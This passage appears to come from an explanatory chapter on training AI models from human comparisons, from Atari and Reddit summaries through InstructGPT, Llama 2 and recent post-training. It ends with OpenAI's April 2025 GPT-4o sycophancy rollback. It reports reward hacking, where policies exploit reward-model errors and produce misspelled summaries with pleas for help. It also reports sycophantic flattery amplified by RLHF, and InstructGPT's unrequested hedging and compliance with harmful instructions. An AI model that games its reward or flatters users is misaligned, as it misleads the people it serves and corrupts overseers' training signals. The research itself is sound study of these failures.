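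In 2017, similar partial credit had helped with the four-legged robot and Enduro. The difference may be that standing upright and catching up with other cars nearly always help achieve the goal, while an agent can keep hitting a ball or walking towards a door without achieving anything. Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably because they showed the full sequence of actions needed to score.

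### Freezing the reward model

In the last experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game, even though the reward model was already fully trained. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

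This is reward hacking, in which the policy finds and repeats behaviour that the reward model overrates. As in 2017, continued comparisons guarded against such failures. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, though scores also dipped temporarily in some of the ordinary runs. The frozen models had learned from a whole successful run, not just from early comparisons as in some of the 2017 runs. They still failed with a new learner, which could reach situations that the first learner had never tried.

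McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes in simpler settings with synthetic labels. In one experiment, they varied how much a simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, trained between rounds of comparisons. More training improved the original policy but made the reward model worse at training a new one. Nearly all the clips showed good running when the robot trained for 8 million steps in total, while the clips from 1 million steps ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips from the longer training contained too little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy needs.

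A further experiment averaged five reward models in a small grid world where the learner had to stay inside a room. Single models sometimes gave high scores to places outside the room that the original policy had hardly visited, and new policies went there. Averaging reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policies had performed about equally well with one reward model or five, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

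## Reddit summaries: comparisons against human-written examples

The researchers in the Atari study had to record an expert's play, but for many kinds of writing, huge numbers of demonstrations already exist, so a model can be trained to imitate them without collecting new ones. On the discussion site Reddit, for example, people who write a long post often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to imitate these summaries, then tested whether human comparisons could improve on the result.

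The OpenAI team started with about 3 million posts and kept 123,169 after filtering for quality and for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. A model had to summarise each post in fewer than 48 tokens for someone who would not see the post. Most summarisation research at the time used news articles, which a program can summarise well just by copying. The labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary supplied with it.

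### What imitation misses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the Reddit summaries raises the probability the model assigns to each human-written summary. The loss can be the same for a false statement as for a harmless change of wording. For example, a model that changes a poster's "boyfriend" to "husband" may have no higher a loss than one that changes it to "partner".

The loss also pushes the model to copy every summary in the dataset, including the poor ones. When labellers later rated summaries on a seven-point scale, they gave the top score to only 23% of those written by Reddit users. Errors can also compound within a summary, as they do in a long game.

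### From summaries to a reward model

The researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on the Reddit summaries with the usual loss, −log π(y|x). They then showed labellers a post and two summaries and asked them to choose the better one. Each summary could come from the fine-tuned model, a later policy or the Reddit user.

The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned model and trained on the Bradley–Terry loss

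loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the post, y₁ is the summary the labeller preferred and y₂ is the other one. The researchers then shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' summaries averaged zero.

Finally, they trained another copy of the fine-tuned model by RL, using an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much each update changes the policy. The policy wrote about a million summaries and learned to maximise

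R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_RL is the policy in training, π_SFT is the fine-tuned model it started from, and the second term is the KL penalty. The team returned to the labellers several times to have them compare summaries from newer policies, and the full dataset reached 64,832 comparisons.

An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought were poor. This time, the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Labellers also wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post, which revealed ambiguities. On a sample of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably came from the difficulty of the task.

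### What the KL penalty does

The penalty depends on the ratio of a summary's current probability to its probability when RL began. If the probability has not changed, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If the summary is now 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is 6.9. The researchers multiply this by a β of 0.05, so the policy loses 0.35 points of reward.

The average of this logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It was 14 for the final policy with 6.7 billion parameters, so a typical summary had become about 1.2 million times as likely. Over a summary of 40 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

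Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two jobs. One is to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, since its scores for anything else are unreliable. The other is to keep the policy's output varied. With no penalty, the policy would earn the most by always writing the single summary with the highest score, and a policy that settles on one style early stops discovering better ones. With the penalty, the best possible policy is

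π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose two summaries were equally likely before RL and their scores differ by 0.1. With β at 0.05, the higher-scoring one becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the lower-scoring one still appears fairly often. A summary that the fine-tuned model would almost never write needs a very high score to become common.

### Results on Reddit and on news articles

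Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times that size, trained only to imitate Reddit users, 43% of the time.

The larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did even better, partly because it wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. When the researchers controlled for length using a statistical model of the labellers' choices, the preference for its summaries over the human-written ones fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size. Labellers gave it full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model, and the improvement was clearest in coverage of important information.

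The dataset is still used, for example in a 2025 comparison of RL with direct training on preferences. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the main result with openly available models. Their best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the Reddit users' summaries nearly 80% of the time, and RL beat SFT at every summary length. However, GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the 2020 figures.

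The gains also held for news articles, which the 2020 feedback models were not trained to summarise. On the seven-point scale, the larger feedback model averaged 5.25 on news, compared with 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model of the same size. A model fine-tuned on news summaries scored 5.4, but its summaries were much longer, at about 300 characters instead of 175. One plausible reason for the transfer is that the labellers judged qualities that matter for any summary, such as accuracy and coverage, while supervised fine-tuning also teaches models the habits of Reddit users.

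### How a model can surpass its examples

A model trained to imitate Reddit users writes summaries that range from careful to careless, as theirs do. Reinforcement learning from human comparisons then makes the better summaries more common.

Selection alone produces some of the improvement. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model generates N summaries and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Labellers preferred the selected summaries to ordinary ones, even though the supervised model had no further training. Huang and colleagues found that most of the tokens in their trained models' summaries were the ones the pretrained model ranked most likely, and they suggest that the ability to summarise comes mostly from pretraining. On this view, the comparisons mainly taught the model which of its existing abilities to use.

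Once the summaries become good, a model trained by imitation is no guide to which one people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often different measures gave the higher score to the one a labeller preferred. For the supervised model, the measure is the probability it assigns to each summary. The supervised model and the reward model each have 6.7 billion parameters.

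| Model that wrote both summaries | Supervised model's probability | Reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 62% | 71% | 69% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| Feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 47% | 62% | 60% |

On the feedback model's summaries, the supervised model's probability predicted labellers' preferences no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other.

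The Reddit users had also set a fairly low standard. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired experienced annotators to summarise Reddit posts from the same dataset. Human judges preferred these summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time. The larger feedback model's 70% is close to that, though the judges were different people. The model therefore wrote better summaries than people who were summarising their own posts for free, and perhaps did about as well as a paid writer.

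### Over-optimisation

As in the Atari games, a policy can exploit its reward model's errors. To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early one, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with those written by Reddit users.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, the labellers' preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher scores were worse. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the final model. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. The policy used the same misspellings and stock phrases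 for posts about gymnastics, old scars and a roommate who kept a guest's rent, though the gist was still understandable.

The reward models may have encouraged such pleas. To test the final models, the researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the summaries. The smaller model preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time, and the larger one about a quarter of the time. Both models also favoured longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model preferred the new version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges.

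This does not show up in the reward that the policy maximises. Huang and colleagues had two runs with smaller models in which the KL divergence rose to about 50 and 85. Both had a higher total reward than the other runs, even after the penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the Reddit users' less than 20% of the time. Some of the output had no spaces between the words.

Measuring the whole curve with human judges would take a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised policies against the smaller models. They could then look up any policy's true score, as the gold model defined it. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the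 gain in true score followed

- best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- RL: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset them. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b for both methods, so policies could move further before getting worse.

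In these RL experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. Policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy had the same gold-model score, whether or not they were trained with a penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. Their gold model also cannot be used to study what happens when people's choices differ from what they want.

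Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper on DPO and similar methods, found that the formula for over-optimisation in RL also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

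Results other than a rise followed by a fall are also possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by its score does no harm. The harm depends on whether a reward model's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds.

### The value of more comparisons

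Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the amount of data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8 with no extra labelling.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times did not help, but using four times as much data did.

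Accuracy does not directly show how much better a policy can become. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

best achievable improvement ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The rule resembles the way the expected best of n draws from a normal distribution grows, which is roughly as √(2 log n). Comparisons help find the best of the answers they cover, but each further improvement requires many more comparisons. If K is already large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. The rule also implies that K should grow in step with log M, so doubling the data justifies increasing K by only about 0.7.

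Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M over the same range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The formula fitted the results closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They used best-of-N and a related method that reweights sampled answers, but have not yet tested the formula with human comparisons or a policy trained by RL.

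### The missing baseline

The supervised and feedback models both learned from Reddit summaries, which the team did not have to write, but only the feedback models used comparisons, which took thousands of labeller hours. The result shows that adding comparisons to a large set of existing demonstrations can bring an improvement that a tenfold increase in model size does not, but not that an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

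To find out, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to pay labellers to spend a similar number of hours writing good summaries and then fine-tune a model on those. They acknowledge this and say it was too expensive.

The missing data could have been substantial. Even 2,000 hours would come to nearly two minutes per comparison, far more than the 3–5 seconds for a pair of robot clips, because the labeller has to read a post and compare two summaries. If a good summary takes five minutes to write, labellers could have written 24,000 in the same time, about a fifth as many as in the Reddit dataset but probably of much higher quality.

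Scheurer and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. For each of 5,000 posts, the same annotator wrote an ideal summary and compared two model-written summaries. GPT-3, fine-tuned on the 5,000 human-written summaries, beat new human-written ones 28.9% of the time. This was hardly better than the 27.3% it reached after fine-tuning on another model's lower-quality summaries. The human-written summaries were of a higher standard than in 2020, so these figures cannot be compared with the earlier 43% and 61%.

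A reward model trained on the comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries. This beat every version that used fine-tuning alone, including one trained on summaries that a model had revised in response to written criticism. The comparisons probably also took less human time, since choosing between two summaries is presumably faster than writing one.

However, the two approaches started from different models. The 64 summaries came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and that outsiders could not fine-tune, while the fine-tuning started from the original GPT-3. Best-of-64 also requires the model to generate 64 summaries for each one it returns. A cleaner test would start from one model and divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of data, as later experiments did.

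## InstructGPT: from a pretrained model to an assistant people rate as helpful

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the same method from summarising Reddit posts to whatever the company's customers asked its language models to do, such as writing stories, answering questions, listing ideas, translating text and explaining code. They started from GPT-3, a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. These had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

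Most of the prompts came from a web page where customers tried out earlier versions of InstructGPT, which had learned only from demonstrations. Labellers wrote the prompts for the first version because customers did not often send plain instructions to GPT-3.

### One prompt through the three stages

One typical prompt is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. The three stages of training used different sets of prompts, but this one can illustrate every stage.

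In the first stage, a labeller writes the story, and GPT-3 learns to imitate it by SFT. The researchers made 16 passes through the demonstrations, although the loss on unseen demonstrations was lowest after the first. Labellers still preferred the models trained for longer, so the imitation loss poorly predicted what people liked.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes between four and nine stories. A labeller rates each one from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it follows the instruction. The labeller then ranks the stories from best to worst, with ties allowed. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learns to predict these rankings. As with the Reddit summaries, the researchers shift its scores so that the human-written answers average zero.

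In the third stage, the policy writes a new story and the reward model scores it, without a person reading it. Another network predicts the score, and training makes the story more likely if its actual score is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Counting the human data

| Stage | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | Human work per prompt |
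|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| RL | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | none |

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each answer can be paired with K − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 rankings therefore contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped.

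The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could carry. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing each ranking as a unit and averaging the loss over its pairs:

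loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here y₁ is the higher-ranked answer in each pair. This also saved computation, since the reward model scored each answer once instead of once per pair.

The demonstrations took less writing than their number suggests. Labellers often wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, and the researchers built several training examples from it. The answers were also short, with a median of about 18 tokens for labeller-written prompts. At the average lengths given in the paper, all the demonstrations, including those held back for validation, total about 620,000 tokens.

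### Results from the base model to RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, then the SFT model, and they liked the RLHF model best. To find a good prompt for GPT-3, two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour looking for text to put before the user's instruction, and the team kept the version that the reward model scored highest.

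The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to other models of the same size.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with the chosen prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the demonstrations | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

The figures for the prompted model and the SFT model are too close to show which was better. Their ranking comes from other comparisons of each model against the SFT model.

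FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Fine-tuning on about a million examples from either one produced a slightly worse model than SFT on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Such collections favour tasks that a program can mark easily, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

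The best-known result concerns size. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the chosen prompt.

The test could have favoured InstructGPT in two ways. First, customers had written the prompts for instruction-following models, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Second, the judges could have shared habits with the people who produced the training data. The team therefore hired another group of labellers from the same suppliers, without a screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

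In a related experiment, reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The original labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted the choices of labellers they hadn't trained on nearly as well as another labeller would have.

The 73.4% is the most relevant figure for judging demonstrations against comparisons, but it has the same weakness as the Reddit result, because only InstructGPT benefited directly from the extra labelling time spent on the 33,207 rankings. The SFT model got some indirect help from them, since the researchers used the reward model to choose which version of it to keep.

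InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The separate effects of training on demonstrations and on comparisons are clearer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, an automatic grader rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, 27% of the SFT model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. The SFT model gave more true answers than GPT-3 (52% compared with 28%), but about half of them were uninformative. The gain from RLHF depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt also told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the share of InstructGPT's answers that were both true and informative fell to 32%, because it declined to answer more often.

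### Losses on standard benchmarks and their repair

RLHF made the models worse at some standard tests, which the researchers call an "alignment tax". The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters, given a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without the repair | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
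| DROP (questions that need reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

To help the model keep its earlier abilities during RL, the researchers also trained it to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight such examples for every answer it wrote. Labellers liked the resulting model about as much as the one without this extra training. But InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, scoring 15.2 compared with 27.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

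Raising the KL penalty to as much as 100 times its usual size did not restore the smallest model's scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on answers to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text covers everything else the model had learned to do.

### What pretraining supplied

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. SFT took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues from this that fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

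The test results fit this view, since the smallest InstructGPT became more helpful without gaining the abilities of the largest GPT-3. People preferred it to the larger model, but it scored only 56% on HellaSwag, where the larger model scored 79%.

InstructGPT also followed instructions in areas where it had received hardly any training. At least 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English, yet it wrote a story in French when asked in French for one about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded to the same request with more story prompts. When asked what a list in a program was for, InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not fully correct, while GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference. They add that GPT-3 does answer the programming question roughly half the time, so in that case training made an existing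 behaviour more reliable.

RL can reinforce only what the policy writes, which supports the same conclusion. InstructGPT wrote 256,000 answers during RL, about eight for each prompt. A kind of answer that the starting model would give once in ten million attempts would probably never have appeared unless training had first made it more common in smaller steps. This argument depends on the training being short, so it applies less to RL runs that use far more compute.

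Some of the model's faults also seem to come from the feedback. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it learned to hedge because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The model also accepted the false premise of a question about why people should eat socks after meditating, probably because few training prompts contained false premises.

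InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. During training, the labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers reversed this order for the final evaluation.

### Whose preferences the model learned

About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through Upwork and Scale AI. They had passed a test of how well they could recognise sensitive content, reply carefully to difficult prompts, and match the researchers' own rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

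Researchers and customers also influenced the result, though less directly than the labellers. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases. Customers chose the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI drew those customers from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees. The labellers had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. Usually only one labeller ranked each set of answers, so the data rarely showed where people would have disagreed.

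Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that these were the right people to ask. They suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, but note that someone would still have to decide whose preferences to use. In January 2022, InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's service for developers, so the preferences of this small group began to affect many more people.

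### Llama 2's move from demonstrations to comparisons

Meta relied even more on comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and then gathered 1,418,091 human comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Many team members had at first preferred demonstrations because each one contains more information and RL had a reputation for instability.

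The first reason for the switch was that paying people to write more demonstrations of the same standard would probably have taught the model little. Results had improved when the team replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with a much smaller number of good ones. The team then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, and found that the model's were often just as good.

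The second reason was the uneven quality of human writing, which had also held back the models that imitated Reddit summaries. People seem to differ less when they choose between two answers, and they can recognise a better answer than they could write. In the team's measurements, the worst answers disappeared over successive rounds of RLHF.

These arguments are reasonable, but 180 examples are a small sample, and the team did not train a model for comparison by spending the same amount of money on demonstrations. The team's broader claim, that RLHF is the fundamental cause of language models' superior writing, is a conjecture.

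Meta asked for one comparison per prompt instead of a ranking, so that its data would cover as many different prompts as possible. The two answers came from different versions of the model. Annotators also stated how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The reward model used this through a margin m, which was larger for clearer preferences:

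loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other. With no margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, it is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

The reward model for helpfulness picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when people had found it significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they could hardly tell the two apart. Its accuracy was still rising as more data arrived. The team collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers every week, because a reward model trained only on older answers soon becomes unreliable, as the Atari and robotics experiments had shown.

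Meta continued to collect both kinds of data for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes new comparisons and SFT examples in every round, with the latest models writing some of the SFT examples. Some comparisons also included an edited version of the preferred answer, which ranked above both originals, so the edit was partly a comparison and partly a demonstration.

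### Comparisons made by AI

A language model can make the comparisons too. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic started with a model already trained on human comparisons to be helpful, and trained it to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. The model criticised and revised its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then trained on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and these judgements provided the reward for RL. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model at least as harmless as one trained on human judgements of harm. People still influenced the model through the principles and their comparisons for helpfulness.

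The main attraction of AI-made comparisons is that they are cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30, while an AI-made one, including the conversation and both answers, costs one or two cents. They spent equal sums on each kind of data and trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first by SFT on the preferred answers and then by DPO. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 AI-made ones. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the models trained on AI-made data did at least as well as those trained on human data.

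Training on 10,000 human comparisons, which cost $13,000, beat the best result from AI-made data for two of the three models on helpfulness, but for none on summarisation. Adding more AI-made data stopped helping after the first few hundred dollars' worth, probably because a single small model wrote all the answers. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. One model's win rate on summarisation fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and it took about 6,000 to recover.

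Splitting a $13,000 budget between the two sources usually gave a worse result than spending it all on the better one.

These results probably understate the value of human judgement. Budgets of up to $1,000 bought fewer human comparisons than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found a reward model needs to do much better than chance, although DPO uses the data differently. The price of an AI-made comparison also leaves out the cost of training the models that wrote and judged the answers. The win rates are based on a language model's judgements. On helpfulness, it agreed with two of the researchers on 72% and 76% of a sample of 50 comparisons, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 80%.

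### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers now call everything after pretraining "post-training", which includes far more than InstructGPT's three stages. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes RL with verifiable rewards or rubrics as a standard stage. A rubric is a list of criteria that a model uses to mark an answer. For the story about the bear, the criteria might be that the bear reaches the beach, that it befriends a seal, that it goes home, and that the story is short. An answer that meets three of the four criteria would score 0.75.

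Rubrics extend RL to tasks that a program can't grade and that would otherwise need people to compare responses. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a model trained with separate criteria for each prompt won 50.7% of blind human comparisons against its starting model, lost 8.7% and tied the rest. The test was small and the judges were not experts.

RL on tasks built by experts can also change a model's behaviour, much as comparisons changed GPT-3's. Before this training, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super could already open an inbox, but in simulated office tasks it often acted without first looking for the information it needed. In 74.3% of the tasks, it never opened the inbox or the Slack messages. After training, this fell to 41.2%.

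Developers still use human preference data, but they often reuse existing collections. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned from two such collections and a set of synthetic safety examples. It is a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it gives scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data and compared every pair of answers that the policy wrote for a prompt. Without a labeller, this gives the same K(K − 1)/2 pairs as an InstructGPT ranking of K answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) took only the prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons and used an existing open reward model for all the scoring.

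Other models now write many of the demonstrations as well. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found that they increasingly used training data from models whose weights anyone can download. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, such models wrote the worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming, and new answers for the chat data.

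Several recent recipes train a specialist for each kind of task and then combine them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist goes through SFT and then RL with a reward suited to its field, and a single model learns from all of them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes in more detail where human preferences fit in. One of its specialists, the "alignment teacher", learned mainly through RLHF, partly from newly collected preference data. Its reward model compared each answer with a fixed answer from another company's model and averaged the scores on several criteria.

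The final model then wrote its own answers, and the specialist for each prompt was used to identify tokens to which it would have assigned a higher or lower probability. The alignment teacher was used for 20% of the prompts in the first round of this training and 30% in the second, which was meant to improve chat and vision. These are percentages of prompts, so the share of training data that came directly from human judgement was probably much smaller.

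Companies disclose less about their closed models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they use it. It also argues that the question of whose feedback a model learns from applies to Constitutional AI, where people choose the principles instead of the answers.

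## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when user approval rewarded flattery

People do not always prefer the answer that helps them most. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after users had liked it in trials. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

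In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality and relied too heavily on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

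A labeller compares answers, but a user who gives a thumbs-up rates only one and is also the person being flattered. OpenAI says that this feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards flattery. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update because users had responded well.

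The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

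### From a slight preference to a consistent habit

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. One answer praises the plan, and another, equally well written, points out its main flaw. If 55% of raters choose the praise, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of

r(praise) − r(criticism) = log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

RL then trains the policy on this gap. As with the Reddit summaries, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). The odds of praise therefore grow by a factor of

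exp(0.20 / β) = (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

With β at 0.05, the value used for the summaries, the factor is about 55. A model that praised half of such plans before RL would praise 98% of them afterward, and one that praised 10% would praise 86%. If β were 1, the model that started at half would praise 55%, matching the raters. With no penalty, the best policy would praise every such plan.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for a single prompt:

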